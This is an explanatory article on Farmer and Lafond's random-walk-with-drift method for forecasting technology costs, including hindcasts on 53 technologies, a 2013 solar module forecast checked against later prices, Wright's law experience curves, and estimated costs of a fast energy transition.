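# Farmer and Lafond's random walk method for forecasting technological progress

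## Setting up the model: cost as a random walk with drift

The random walk method is a statistical procedure for forecasting a technology's future cost from its past costs alone. J. Doyne Farmer and François Lafond, of the Institute for New Economic Thinking in Oxford, introduced the method and, in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2016), derived its formulas and tested them on 53 technologies, from transistors to beer. It produces a distributional forecast, which gives probabilities for a range of outcomes instead of a single number. Lafond's *Forecasting technological progress* (2025) reviews a decade of the institute's work on this family of models.

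### Why a trend needs error bars

Farmer and Lafond start with three technologies used to generate electricity. Over about 150 years, the inflation-adjusted price of coal has fluctuated by a factor of about three, with no long-term trend. Electricity from US nuclear plants has become two or three times more expensive since the early plants. A watt of capacity in solar photovoltaic modules (the panels alone, without installation or storage) cost $256 in 1956, or about $1,910 in 2013 dollars. By 2013 it cost $0.82, a fall by a factor of about 2,330.

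Solar is the best bet if those three lines continue, but they might not. Over the next 20 years, coal could become much cheaper and solar could become more expensive again.

A single predicted number is no answer to the sceptic, because it could equally well come from a near certainty or a wild guess. Planners also need to know how likely the bad outcomes are. Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos make the general point in the section of their online forecasting textbook called *3.5 Prediction intervals*: without a range around it, a point forecast can be almost worthless. Experts' forecasts of US nuclear costs, which Farmer and Lafond cite as a warning, were too low by roughly a factor of three for several decades. (They still want expert opinion used alongside their method. Their complaint is that nobody can easily tell how accurate it is.)

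### Log cost and Moore's law

The method works with log cost, the natural logarithm of a technology's inflation-adjusted unit cost. Equal steps in log cost correspond to equal percentage changes in cost. A step of −0.10 is a fall of about 9.5%, whether the cost starts at $1,000 or $1, and a step of −0.69 halves the cost.

Gordon Moore of the chipmaker Intel famously predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers later found roughly exponential improvement in many products that have nothing to do with computing, though usually at a much slower pace. Moore's law in its generalised form is the rule that a technology's cost falls exponentially with time, at a rate particular to that technology. If y(t) is log cost in year t, the rule is a straight line:

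y(t) = y(0) + μt

The slope μ, called the drift, is the average yearly change in log cost. It is negative when the technology is getting cheaper. Across Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, it ranges from about −0.84 a year for DNA sequencing to −0.01 for carbon black, a pigment and rubber filler.

No real cost record follows a perfectly straight line, so a forecaster has to make an assumption about the deviations from it. That assumption affects the error bars more than the slope does.

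*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013), the method's immediate predecessor, handled deviations in the traditional way. It tested six forecasting rules, including Moore's law and Wright's law, on 62 technologies. Under Wright's law, cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. For each rule, Nagy and colleagues took the data before some past date, fitted a line by least squares (the line with the smallest total squared distance from the points), and checked its predictions against later data. Wright's law was slightly more accurate than Moore's.

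A fitted line need not pass through the latest observation. When Nagy and colleagues forecast the price of solar electricity, their data ended in 2009, after several years in which material costs had pushed prices up. The fitted line ran well below the last point, so the forecast for the next year was a sudden drop. They knew they could start each forecast from the last point instead, but chose fitted lines because earlier authors had presented the rules that way and because the errors were more stable. Their best guess for 2020 was 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, with a range of 3 to 12 cents. They warned that the range showed typical deviations, not confidence limits, so readers could not attach a probability to it.

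### Temporary errors or permanent shocks

The traditional model is a trend line with temporary errors:

y(t) = y(0) + μt + e(t)

Here e(t) is a random error that affects year t only. Farmer and Lafond replace it with a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Each year's change in log cost is now a constant average change μ plus a random shock n(t) that never fades. Chaining the years together gives

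y(t) = y(0) + μt + n(1) + n(2) + … + n(t)

Without shocks, both equations reduce to Moore's law. They differ in how a shock affects later prices. Suppose a shortage of materials raises the price of panels 20% above the trend. The trend line model predicts that next year's price will be back on the line, while the random walk predicts that the 20% increase will persist and future declines will start from the higher level.

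The two models therefore imply very different uncertainty about the distant future. Clements and Hendry (2000), in *Forecasting with Difference-stationary and Trend-stationary Models*, first assume that the forecaster knows the true slope and starting level. A trend-line forecast for 20 years ahead is then as reliable as one for next year, whereas the variance of a random walk's forecast error grows in proportion to the number of years ahead. The textbook section *9.4 Stochastic and deterministic trends* fits both models to the yearly count of foreign visitors to Australia from 1980 to 2010. Both put growth at 0.17 million visitors a year, but the standard error on that figure is 0.009 with a trend line and 0.039 with a random walk, and the random walk's forecast ranges are wider.

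A forecaster who picks the wrong model can greatly misjudge the uncertainty. Clements and Hendry simulated random walks of 100 periods and fitted trend lines to them. The regression's standard error for the growth rate was about 0.04 percentage points, but the estimates actually scattered by about 0.51 points, twelve times as much. The opposite mistake, fitting a random walk to data that return to a trend line, overstated the uncertainty about tenfold.

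The two models are more evenly matched in accuracy. If 30 years of data come from a random walk, their formulas put the trend line's squared error at roughly five times the random walk's one year ahead and about 1.3 times at 30 years. If the data come from the trend-line model instead, the random walk's squared error is about 1.8 times the trend line's at one year and 3 times at 30 years.

Most of the available technology cost series are too short, often 15 or 20 points, for standard tests to show which model fits best. Farmer and Lafond instead chose the random walk because it gave more accurate forecasts on average, especially a few years out, and because it is simple enough for them to derive a formula for its forecast errors. They use the formula to check the error bars across many technologies at once.

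### Making the forecast

The procedure needs one choice, the estimation window m, which is the number of past yearly changes to use. A window of m changes requires m + 1 years of data. Take an invented technology with six years of costs, so that m = 5:

| Year | Cost | Log cost | Change in log cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 | 4.605 | |
| 1 | $88 | 4.477 | −0.128 |
| 2 | $85 | 4.443 | −0.035 |
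| 3 | $70 | 4.248 | −0.194 |
| 4 | $66 | 4.190 | −0.059 |
| 5 | $60 | 4.094 | −0.095 |

The estimated drift is the average of the five changes. The intermediate values cancel in the sum, so the average is the last log cost minus the first, divided by m, which is (4.094 − 4.605)/5 = −0.102. The textbook section *3.1 Some simple forecasting methods* describes this geometrically as drawing a line through the first and last observations and extending it into the future.

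The volatility K is the standard deviation of the yearly changes. We estimate it by squaring each change's distance from the drift, adding up the squares, dividing by m − 1 and taking the square root. For the invented technology, K is about 0.062. The years in the middle of the window affect only this estimate.

The forecast for a horizon of τ years starts at the latest observation and adds the drift τ times:

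forecast of y(t+τ) = y(t) + τ × (estimated drift)

Ten years ahead this gives 4.094 − 1.022 = 3.073, and undoing the logarithm gives $21.60.

If shocks are permanent, estimating the drift from only the first and last observations discards no information about it. However, the forecast is sensitive to the last observation, which sets its starting level and helps determine its slope. Had the final cost been $66 instead of $60, a 10% difference, the ten-year forecast would have been $28.75, a third higher. A longer estimation window reduces this sensitivity.

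The $21.60 is a forecast of the median cost, so the actual cost is equally likely to be above or below it. The model assumes that log cost follows a normal distribution, which is symmetric, so its mean and median are the same. Converting logs back into dollars preserves the median, since half the outcomes still lie on each side. But the mean in dollars is higher than the median because the distribution has a long tail of high costs, and the gap widens as uncertainty grows. Far enough ahead, uncertainty about the drift makes the expected cost rise without limit even while the median keeps falling. Farmer and Lafond prefer the median partly because it requires no estimate of the variance, which makes it simpler and more robust. The ends of a forecast range also keep their probabilities when converted to dollars, but they are no longer equally far from the median.

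### How large the errors should be

The forecast error is the actual log cost minus the forecast. Subtracting one equation from the other leaves two parts:

error = τ × (true drift − estimated drift) + the sum of the next τ shocks

Each future shock has variance K², and the shocks are independent, so together they contribute τK². The drift estimate is an average of m past changes, each with variance K², so its own variance is K²/m. The forecast multiplies any mistake in the drift by τ, which multiplies the variance by τ², giving τ²K²/m. Past and future shocks are independent of each other, so the two contributions simply add:

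error variance = K²(τ + τ²/m)

The τ term comes from future shocks and would remain even with unlimited past data. The τ²/m term comes from not knowing the drift, and it grows faster with the horizon. The two are equal when τ = m, so when the forecast horizon is longer than the window of past data, error in the estimated drift adds more uncertainty than future shocks do. Clements and Hendry derive the same expression for random walks in general, crediting earlier work by Sampson.

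To compare a volatile technology such as computer memory with a placid one such as milk, Farmer and Lafond divide each error by the technology's estimated volatility. The average square of this normalised error is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The factor in front accounts for having to estimate K from the same few observations. Sometimes costs vary unusually little in those years, so the estimate of K is too small, and dividing an ordinary error by it gives a very large result. For the same reason, the normalised error, when further divided by the square root of τ + τ²/m, follows a Student t distribution with m − 1 degrees of freedom. This is a bell curve with fatter tails than the normal, especially when m is small. The factor applies only when m is greater than 3, because the variance is infinite at m = 3.

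For a ten-year horizon with m = 5, the shock term is 10, the drift term is 100/5 = 20, and the factor is 4/2 = 2, so the normalised squared error is 60. With m = 16, the drift term falls to 6.25 and the factor to 15/13, which gives a total of about 18.8. Taking square roots, the typical forecast error is 7.7 times the volatility with the short window and 4.3 times with the long one. A longer history therefore reduces the error considerably, provided that the drift and volatility have stayed the same throughout it.

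For the hypothetical technology, these formulas give a 95% range of roughly $8 to $56 around the median of $21.60. Using the normal distribution and treating the estimated volatility as exact would give a range of $11 to $42.

The Student t distribution here depends only on m, not on the technology's drift, its volatility or the forecast horizon. If the model is right, normalized errors from forecasts of solar panels three years ahead and polystyrene twelve years ahead should follow the same distribution. Researchers can therefore pool them into a much larger test than any single series of 15 or 20 points would allow.

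### When one year's shock carries into the next

In the plain random walk, each year's shock is independent of the last. Actual cost changes tend to persist, so a year of unusually fast decline often comes before another. Some of this persistence may be an artefact, because many of the data are yearly averages. If a cost jumps halfway through a year, that year's average includes only half the jump, and the rest appears in the next year's average.

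Farmer and Lafond therefore add a single parameter, the autocorrelation θ, for how far one year's shock carries into the next year's change:

y(t) − y(t−1) = μ + v(t) + θv(t−1)

The v's are independent shocks with variance σ². The model is still a random walk with drift, and setting θ = 0 restores the plain version. Farmer and Lafond chose this form mainly for simplicity, and say that other forms would be quite plausible given such short series.

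A positive θ widens the error bars because each shock moves cost by v in its own year and by a further θv the next, for a lasting effect of (1 + θ)v. Over a long horizon, each year therefore adds about (1 + θ)²σ² to the variance. The volatility K is measured from single-year changes, so K² is only (1 + θ²)σ². Using this K in the plain formula understates the variance by about 2θσ² a year.

The full error variance is σ²A*, where

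A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m−1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)

In the normalised formula, A*/(1 + θ²) replaces τ + τ²/m. This makes almost no difference one year ahead, since K already measures how much cost moves in a single year. But ten years ahead, with m = 16 and θ = 0.63 (the value that best matched the errors of Farmer and Lafond's test forecasts), the normalised squared error rises from 18.8 to about 34, which makes the error bars about a third wider.

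Farmer and Lafond leave the point forecast unchanged, since using θ to adjust it improved accuracy by only a few percent, even one year ahead. The formula with A* is an approximation because it assumes that the forecast error and the estimated volatility are independent. In simulations it was excellent for windows above 30 years and reasonable above about 15, but poor at m = 5, so they simulate the expected errors directly for short windows.

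## Setting the error bars: hindcasts on 53 technologies and the solar forecast

The error formulas give forecast ranges the right width only if costs behave like a random walk with drift. Farmer and Lafond tested this with hindcasts. Like Nagy and colleagues, they forecast from past dates using only earlier data and compared the results with what happened. They wanted to know whether the method is calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. A calibrated 95% range contains the actual cost about 95 times in 100.

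### The data

Most of the data came from the Santa Fe Institute's Performance Curve Database. Béla Nagy and his collaborators had built it by searching the literature for cost records, which they chose mainly by availability. After removing near-duplicates, Farmer and Lafond had 66 technologies. They wanted only improving ones, so they kept the 53 whose drift was significantly below zero (a one-sided t-test at the 10% level). The 13 they dropped included crude oil, corn and nuclear electricity.

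Of the 53 technologies that remained, 39 are chemicals, which here include metals such as aluminium. The rest are mostly computer hardware, energy technologies and consumer goods. Thirty-five series have between 10 and 20 yearly values, and the longest, for US milk, has 79. Many of the chemical series stop abruptly because they come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. They therefore don't cover the oil shock of 1973, which would have been a hard test of forecasts for products made from oil.

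Technologies that improve faster also turn out to be more volatile. A straight line fitted across the 53 gives

K = 0.02 − 0.76μ

with an R² of 0.87, so the line accounts for 87% of the variation in volatility. For a drift of −0.10 it predicts a volatility of about 0.10, and for a drift of −0.50 about 0.40. Individual technologies can be well off the line: solar modules have a drift of −0.10 but a volatility of 0.15, while transistors have a drift of −0.50 and a volatility of only 0.24. Five very fast improvers (DNA sequencing, hard drives, transistors, memory chips and laser diodes) probably account for much of the high R², since nearly all the others have drifts between −0.01 and −0.12. Fitting the logarithms of both quantities, which reduces the influence of those five, gives an R² of 0.73.

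Farmer and Lafond knew of no reason to expect this relationship in advance. They suggest that investment in technology may involve a trade-off between risk and return, or that fast improvement may amplify fluctuations.

### How the hindcasts worked

The main test used an estimation window of m = 5, so each forecast used six years of data. A window this small is a poor choice for a real forecast, but it leaves more of each short series for testing. In a 20-year series, the first hindcast date is year 6, and the method forecasts every year from 7 to 20. The window then moves forward one year at a time, for a total of 105 forecasts. Across the 53 technologies, 8,212 forecasts were possible, of which 6,391 had horizons of 20 years or less.

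The number of forecasts grows roughly with the square of a series' length, so long series account for a disproportionate share. Milk alone supplies 1,270 of the 6,391 forecasts, about a fifth. Farmer and Lafond checked that giving every technology equal weight did not change the results qualitatively. Reweighting does not add data at long horizons, though, and only nine of the 53 series are long enough for even one 20-year hindcast.

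The 6,391 errors are also far from independent. Two forecasts of the price of milk made a year apart, for example, share most of their past data and most of their future shocks. Standard significance tests assume independence, so Farmer and Lafond used simulations instead. They generated 53 artificial series with the same lengths, drifts and volatilities as the real ones, ran the same hindcasts on them, and recorded the errors. They repeated this thousands of times to see how much the results would vary by chance if the model were true.

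The simulation accounts for the overlap within each series but not for shocks that hit many technologies at once, such as a recession or a jump in energy prices, because it treats each technology separately. The real data therefore probably contain less independent evidence than the simulated data do.

### What the hindcasts showed

Forecast errors grew with the horizon at about the predicted rate. Farmer and Lafond had thought it quite plausible that errors would grow faster, because changing trends can produce "long memory", in which the influence of past shocks fades very slowly. They found no strong support for this possibility.

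The plain random walk, with the autocorrelation θ set to 0, correctly predicted how the errors grew with the forecast horizon. But its predicted squared errors were too small by about a factor of two, far more than chance could explain. Setting θ to 0.63 matched the observed errors well at nearly all horizons, although errors at one and two years were still somewhat larger than predicted.

After rescaling with θ = 0.63, the distribution of the pooled errors was also close to the Student t distribution that the theory predicts. Farmer and Lafond measured the remaining gap in three ways and compared it with the gaps in 10,000 simulated datasets. Between 16% and 21% of the simulated datasets had a larger gap, so the real one was not unusual. With θ = 0.25, about 1% or less of the simulated datasets had a larger gap.

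Longer windows gave smaller errors, roughly as expected if each technology's drift and volatility stay constant. Farmer and Lafond compared windows of 4, 8, 12 and 16 years in detail, and the longest was best. Windows of up to 35 years gave similar results, but only five technologies have enough data for windows that long. Forecasters should therefore generally use all the available data, unless they have a specific reason to think the old data no longer apply.

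At long horizons, progress was slightly slower than forecast. This bias was not statistically significant up to 11 years ahead. There was some evidence of bias at longer horizons, but it came from a shrinking number of technologies.

### Where θ = 0.63 comes from

The series are too short for a useful estimate of each technology's autocorrelation, so Farmer and Lafond used one value for all of them. They estimated this value in two ways and got different results.

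The direct way to estimate θ is to measure it in each full series and average the results. Eight series gave values at or near +1 or −1, a sign that the estimation had failed. The values for the other 45 averaged 0.27, and 35 of them were positive. Weighting each technology by its number of forecasts gave an average of 0.25.

Farmer and Lafond estimated θ indirectly by simulating 3,000 datasets for each candidate value and choosing the value whose forecast errors best matched the observed errors across the 20 horizons. This gave θ = 0.63.

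For long windows and horizons, θ multiplies the error variance by about (1 + θ)²/(1 + θ²), which is 1.9 at θ = 0.63 and 1.5 at θ = 0.25. So the autocorrelation measured in the series explains only about half of the extra variance. Either something else accounts for the rest, or the short series give badly misleading estimates of θ, which Farmer and Lafond think possible. They ruled out occasional extreme shocks by simulating random walks with fat-tailed noise, which raised the errors mainly at short horizons, whereas the real errors were too large at all horizons. Gradual changes in drift are another possible cause. It seems safest to treat 0.63 as a correction that gives error bars of the right width, rather than as a measurement of how strongly one year's shock carries into the next.

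### Are the error bars calibrated?

Farmer and Lafond chose θ to match the same errors that it then explains, which raises a worry about circularity. They acknowledge this, and reply that they fitted only one parameter to more than 6,000 forecasts. This is a fairly convincing defence of the shape of the results, because changing θ can raise or lower the whole error curve but cannot also make the errors grow at the right rate over 20 horizons, shrink correctly with longer windows and follow a Student t distribution. It is less convincing for the average width of the error bars, which θ controls. A stricter test would estimate θ on some technologies and check it on others.

 

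Selection is a more serious problem. Farmer and Lafond kept a technology only if it had improved over its full record. Suppose a cost fell for ten years and then climbed back. A forecaster in year ten would have predicted further declines and been badly wrong, but the series could fail the significance test and drop out of the sample. The remaining hindcasts would then look better than real forecasts made at the time. Farmer and Lafond repeated the analysis 10,000 times with a random half of the technologies removed, and the errors grew in the same pattern. But this check cannot detect the problem, because every random half came from the same 53 technologies. The effect may be modest, since only 13 series failed the test and several of those are commodities such as crude oil and corn.

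The data also leave out most changes in quality. Televisions, for example, improved enormously over the decades, so their prices understate the progress. A few series record prices instead of costs, so they also reflect changes in profit margins. Farmer and Lafond reply that cleaner data would probably make the forecasts more accurate, and that dropping every questionable series would leave them with very little data. This is a reasonable defence of the method's accuracy, but it does not show that error bars tuned on noisy data have the right width for clean data.

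Some of the cost curves appear to flatten towards the end, like the top of an S. If technologies usually age this way, forecasts that assume a constant drift will be too optimistic far ahead, and the slight bias beyond 11 years points in that direction. Farmer and Lafond's own group does use S-curves, but Wagenvoort, Lafond and colleagues (2026), in *Universality and predictability of technology diffusion*, use them to forecast how widely a technology will spread, not what it will cost. Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, identifies biases in the standard ways of estimating these curves.

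Farmer and Lafond have a good answer to the general objection that trends break. Their data contain several clear breaks, and the error bars are based partly on the method's errors in forecasting across them. The error bars therefore account for breaks of about the size and frequency found in the sample, but not for kinds of break that the sample lacks.

### The solar forecast from 2013

Farmer and Lafond applied the method to solar modules, starting from the 2013 price of $0.82 per watt. They used all 33 yearly changes, which gave a drift of −0.10 and a volatility of 0.15. The volatility is fairly high because module prices strayed far from their trend in the early 2000s. They used a normal distribution because the Student t distribution is close to it with a window this long.

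The horizon for 2030 is 17 years, so the forecast log cost is 17 × 0.10 = 1.7 below its 2013 level, and the median price is $0.82 × e^(−1.7), or about $0.15. With θ = 0.63, A*/(1 + θ²) is about 47.4. The standard deviation is the square root of that, 6.88, times the volatility of 0.15, or 1.03 log units.

A price in 2030 at or above the 2013 level would be 1.7/1.03 = 1.65 standard deviations above the median, which has a probability of about 5%. The choice of θ matters a good deal here:

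| θ | Standard deviation for 2030 | 95% range | Chance of no fall by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | $0.03 to $0.67 | 1.3% |
| 0.25 | 0.91 | $0.03 to $0.90 | 3.1% |
| 0.63 | 1.03 | $0.02 to $1.13 | 5.0% |

Apart from θ, nothing in the forecast comes from other technologies, whose role was to show that the error bars could be trusted.

The same approach gives the chance that one technology will undercut another. The authors considered a hypothetical rival that starts at a third of solar's price and, like coal, has no trend. They took the rival's log cost minus solar's. If both costs follow the model independently, this difference has a normal distribution, with

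mean = −ln 3 + 0.10τ

variance = (K² of solar + K² of the rival) × A*/(1 + θ²)

Solar is cheaper whenever the difference is positive. The mean difference reaches zero after (ln 3)/0.10, or about 11 years, so solar has an even chance of being cheaper in 2024. More volatility in the rival's price does not change that date, but it moves the odds before and after it closer to even. If the rival's price never changes, solar has a 10% chance of being cheaper after 5 years and a 78% chance after 20. If the rival is as volatile as solar, the chances are 18% and 71%.

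The rival is hypothetical because solar electricity also requires installation, land, financing and eventually storage, and Farmer and Lafond had no consistent historical data on those costs. The assumption of independence could also fail for two real energy technologies, since a rise in interest rates or material prices may affect both.

### How the forecast has done so far

For 2024 the forecast has a median of $0.27 and a standard deviation of 0.77, which gives a 95% range of $0.06 to $1.24. For 2025 the median is $0.25 and the range is $0.05 to $1.23. All dollar figures are in 2013 dollars.

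Finding the right price to compare is hard. Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2026) is widely used, but it ends in 2024 and joins three sources. It uses Farmer and Lafond's data only for 2004 to 2009, and benchmark prices for modules sold in Europe from 2010. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report from the International Renewable Energy Agency, has more recent European prices. It gives 2025 averages of $0.27 per watt for bifacial modules, which collect light on both sides and had 68% of the market, and $0.15 for the "high efficiency" category.

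The table converts these prices to 2013 dollars using an exchange rate of $1.05 per euro and the rise in the US GDP deflator since 2013, which was about 33% by 2024 and 36% by 2025. The last column shows the probability that the 2013 forecast assigned to a price that low or lower.

| Module price | Original figure | In 2013 dollars | Forecast median | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bifacial, 2024 average, from Dardour and colleagues | $0.28 | $0.21 | $0.27 | 36% |
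| Bifacial, 2025 average | $0.27 | $0.20 | $0.25 | 39% |
| High efficiency, 2025 average | $0.15 | $0.11 | $0.25 | 16% |
| "Low cost", early 2026 | $0.07 | $0.05 | $0.22 | 4% |

Prices have fallen somewhat faster than the median forecast, but all four are inside the 95% range. The choice of price series affects this comparison more than the conversion to 2013 dollars does. PV Tech's *European module prices continue to decline in December* reports a price of €0.088 for bifacial modules at the end of 2024, based on data from the wholesaler sun.store. That is about $0.07 in 2013 dollars, a third of the figure in the table's first row. Under the forecast, a price that low had a probability of about 4%.

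Recent prices may also be a poor guide to costs. According to IEA PVPS (2025), the International Energy Agency's solar power programme, extreme overcapacity from 2023 pushed module prices down to unsustainable levels. Dardour and colleagues describe Chinese companies selling modules close to or below manufacturing cost. If so, the underlying cost is higher than one would infer from these prices, and probably nearer to the forecast median. A new forecast starting from a 2025 price would carry any temporary discount forward indefinitely.

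This outcome mildly supports the point forecast. Judging by the bifacial price, the median was off by about a quarter, while a forecast that solar's long decline would stop in 2013 would have been off by a factor of about four. The outcome is very weak evidence about calibration, because we would expect a single result to fall inside a wide range under nearly any sensible set of error bars. The 2025 bifacial price is about 1.3 times as likely under θ = 0 as under θ = 0.63, and the high-efficiency price is about 0.9 times as likely, so these prices don't show whether the error bars needed widening. Checking the same forecast every year won't help much either, since the 2024 and 2025 errors share 11 of their 12 yearly shocks. A real test would need new outcomes for many technologies, preferably ones whose costs do not all depend on the same energy prices and factories.

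## Forecasting costs from planned production: Wright's law and the energy transition

The random walk forecast for solar panel prices depends only on past prices and the date. It gives the same median price for 2030 whether the world builds ten times as many panels by then or none. A government deciding whether to subsidise solar power needs to know how the extra panels would affect the price.

Wright's law, named after Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aircraft production, makes that connection. In logarithms it is a straight line:

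y = y(0) + ωx

Here y is log cost, x is the natural logarithm of cumulative production, and ω is the experience exponent, which is negative when cost falls as production accumulates. Each doubling of cumulative production multiplies cost by 2^ω. The percentage fall per doubling, 1 − 2^ω, is called the learning rate.

Researchers usually fit this line by least squares and treat deviations from it as temporary. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, instead made the shocks permanent, as Farmer and Lafond had done for Moore's law:

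y(t) − y(t−1) = ω[x(t) − x(t−1)] + η(t)

The change in log cost is ω times the change in log cumulative production, plus a random shock η(t) with standard deviation σ. They estimate ω by regressing the yearly changes in log cost on the yearly changes in x, with the line forced through zero. The forecast is the latest log cost plus ω times the planned increase in x. Its error variance is

σ²[τ + (planned increase in x)²/(sum of squared past yearly increases in x)]

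The τ term comes from future shocks, as before. The other term comes from error in ω and grows with the planned increase in production, which multiplies that error. Lafond and colleagues also included an autocorrelation parameter, ρ, the counterpart of θ in the time-based model, and set it to 0.19 for all technologies.

For solar modules they had 41 years of data, which gave ω = −0.38, a learning rate of about 23%, and σ = 0.145. Cumulative production had grown by an average of 0.318 log units a year, or 37%. With those estimates, the method gives roughly these prices ten years ahead, as a share of the starting price:

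| Yearly growth in cumulative production | Doublings in ten years | Median price | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 37% | 4.6 | 30% | 10% to 94% |
| 17% | 2.3 | 55% | 19% to 158% |
| 8% | 1.1 | 74% | 26% to 210% |

The large overlap between the ranges overstates the doubt about which plan leads to cheaper panels. If the same shocks would occur under either plan, they cancel in the comparison, leaving only the error in ω. Growth of 37% instead of 17% then makes panels 45% cheaper, with a 95% range of about 30% to 57%. The comparison assumes that production causes the fall in cost, which is disputed.

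### Why production adds so little accuracy

Lafond and colleagues ran hindcasts on 51 of Farmer and Lafond's 53 technologies, leaving out DNA sequencing, for which they had no production data, and electric ranges, whose production had not grown. They gave the Wright's law forecasts the production figures for the years being forecast, which a real forecaster would not have. Even so, these forecasts were only slightly more accurate than the time-based ones. The improvement was clearest at the longest horizons, where there were few forecasts to compare. Both methods usually missed in the same direction and by a similar amount.

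The reason is that cumulative production tends to grow steadily. If x rises by the same amount r every year, the equation becomes

y(t) − y(t−1) = ωr + η(t)

This is the random walk with drift μ = ωr. For solar, −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121, which matches the drift measured directly from prices to three decimal places. (The 2013 forecast used a drift of −0.10 because it used a different price series.) The two solar forecasts are almost identical, but the Wright's law range is slightly narrower.

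Yearly production can be quite erratic, but cumulative production fluctuates less because it is a running total. If log production grows by g a year with volatility s, the volatility of cumulative production is approximately s√tanh(g/2). When production grows by about 10% a year, this is less than a quarter of the volatility of production.

Steady growth also makes ω hard to interpret. Milk has a very high estimated learning rate, 83%, but its cumulative production grew by only 0.7% a year. At that rate, a doubling takes about a century, so the 78-year record does not cover a single doubling. The estimate also depends on a guess about how much milk farmers had produced before the record began.

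Lafond and colleagues consider Moore's law simpler than Wright's law and almost as accurate when production is likely to stay on its trend. Wright's law is more useful when a policy would move production off its trend, but most of the historical series contain few such departures to learn from.

### Does building more make things cheaper?

Falling prices may also raise production. William Nordhaus argued in *The Perils of the Learning Model for Modeling Endogenous Technological Change* (2014) that this makes learning rates an unreliable guide to policy.

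Suppose a product's log cost falls by 0.10 a year for reasons unrelated to production. Each 1% fall in price raises sales by 2%, and sales would grow by 0.10 log units a year even at a constant price. Log production then grows by 0.30 a year. A researcher who fits Wright's law to these data will find ω = −0.33, a learning rate of 21%, even though producing more has no effect on cost. A subsidy based on that estimate would not reduce the cost of making the product.

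In *Can Stimulating Demand Drive Costs Down?*, Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2022) studied US military production during the Second World War because the demands of the war, rather than lower prices, largely determined how much the government ordered. According to INET Oxford's summary of the study, production also rose and then fell, so production, cumulative production and time did not all move together. This let the researchers estimate their effects separately. Growing experience and a trend over time each accounted for roughly half of the fall in costs.

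This is much better evidence of causation than an ordinary experience curve, and it suggests that both simple laws are incomplete. The even split may not apply to solar panels, since wartime factories made different products under unusual pressure. If it did, ω would be about −0.19, and the rest of the decline would come from time alone. Raising growth from 17% to 37% a year for ten years would then make panels about 26% cheaper, instead of 45%.

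### What a fast energy transition would cost

*Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) used these forecasts to estimate the cost of replacing fossil fuels worldwide. It applied the random-shock version of Wright's law to solar power, wind power, batteries and electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water. For each technology, it estimated ω and the size of the shocks from that technology's own history, but kept ρ at 0.19.

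That choice narrows the forecasts' error bars slightly. When Lafond and colleagues instead chose ρ to match the observed forecast errors, they got values around 0.4, though the result varied with the window and horizon. Using 0.4 would make the error bars about a tenth wider.

Way and colleagues first ran hindcasts on the four technologies, using actual deployment. Most later costs for solar, wind and batteries fell inside the 95% ranges. The electrolyser forecasts were less accurate, and their ranges were much wider because the data series is short and volatile.

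They also looked at past projections from integrated assessment models, the large energy and economic models behind many of the scenarios used by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). In 2,905 projections, the cost of solar systems fell by an average of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020, and never by as much as 6%. The actual fall was 15% a year. The modellers did not intend these projections as forecasts, but policymakers who used them that way would have been badly misled.

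Coal, oil and gas prices have no long-term trend, so Way and colleagues used a different model for fossil fuels. Each year, the log price moves part of the way back towards its long-run average and receives a new shock. Shocks therefore fade, and the forecast range eventually stops widening. The 95% range for oil in 2050 is $20 to $110 a barrel, regardless of how much oil people use. The corresponding range for solar electricity, with fast deployment, is roughly $2 to $40 per megawatt-hour.

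The authors then wrote three scenarios for the years to 2070:

- **Fast Transition:** Solar, wind and batteries grow at slightly below their long-term rates for about a decade, and electrolysers keep their current rate for two decades. Growth then slows as these technologies become dominant. Fossil fuels are almost gone by around 2050.
- **Slow Transition:** The growth of clean technologies slows immediately, and fossil fuels last until around 2070.
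- **No Transition:** Fossil fuels continue to dominate.

All three scenarios provide the same energy services, such as heat, light and transport, and total demand grows by 2% a year. The model covers about 90% of the energy people use. To estimate a scenario's cost, Way and colleagues simulated many possible price paths for each technology, multiplied the prices by the planned quantities, and added up the results. They discounted future costs, so a dollar spent in 2060 counts for less than one spent today.

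In 2050, the expected cost of the energy system is $514 billion a year lower in the Fast Transition than with No Transition. Over the whole period, the expected savings are:

| | 1.4% discount rate | 5% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| Energy costs only | about $12 trillion | about $5 trillion |
| Including climate damage | $88 to $775 trillion | $31 to $255 trillion |

The ranges in the second row reflect different values for the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, from $30 to $300 and rising over time, rather than forecast uncertainty. On energy costs alone, the Fast Transition has about an 80% chance of being cheaper than No Transition, and this probability hardly changes with the discount rate. Another scenario, in which nuclear power replaces most fossil fuels, costs about $25 trillion more than No Transition at the 1.4% rate.

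### Grids, cost floors and assumed growth

Cheap solar panels alone do not make an energy system cheap, because solar and wind also need larger grids, and storage for when the sun is down and the wind is weak. Way and colleagues include both. They had too little data to forecast grid costs, so they assumed that these would not fall. Grid spending in 2050 is about $670 billion a year in the Fast Transition and $530 billion with No Transition. The extra $140 billion is much less than the saving on energy.

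Long-term storage is harder to assess because it relies on electrolysers, which have the least reliable forecasts. *The structure of technological learning* (2026) finds that projections of electrolyser costs can change substantially with the structure of the learning model, even when the learning rate stays the same. For example, the projections depend on whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for other designs or regions. The error bars in Way and colleagues' model reflect past volatility and uncertainty about ω, but not the choice of model structure.

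Many energy models also include a floor below which a technology's cost cannot fall. Way and colleagues impose none, because they know of no empirical evidence for such floors and solar costs have already fallen below many that modellers had set. That is a good reason to distrust the old floors, but the cost of materials, land or labour could still set a real limit. Such a limit would matter most for the cheapest outcomes, such as solar electricity at $2 per megawatt-hour.

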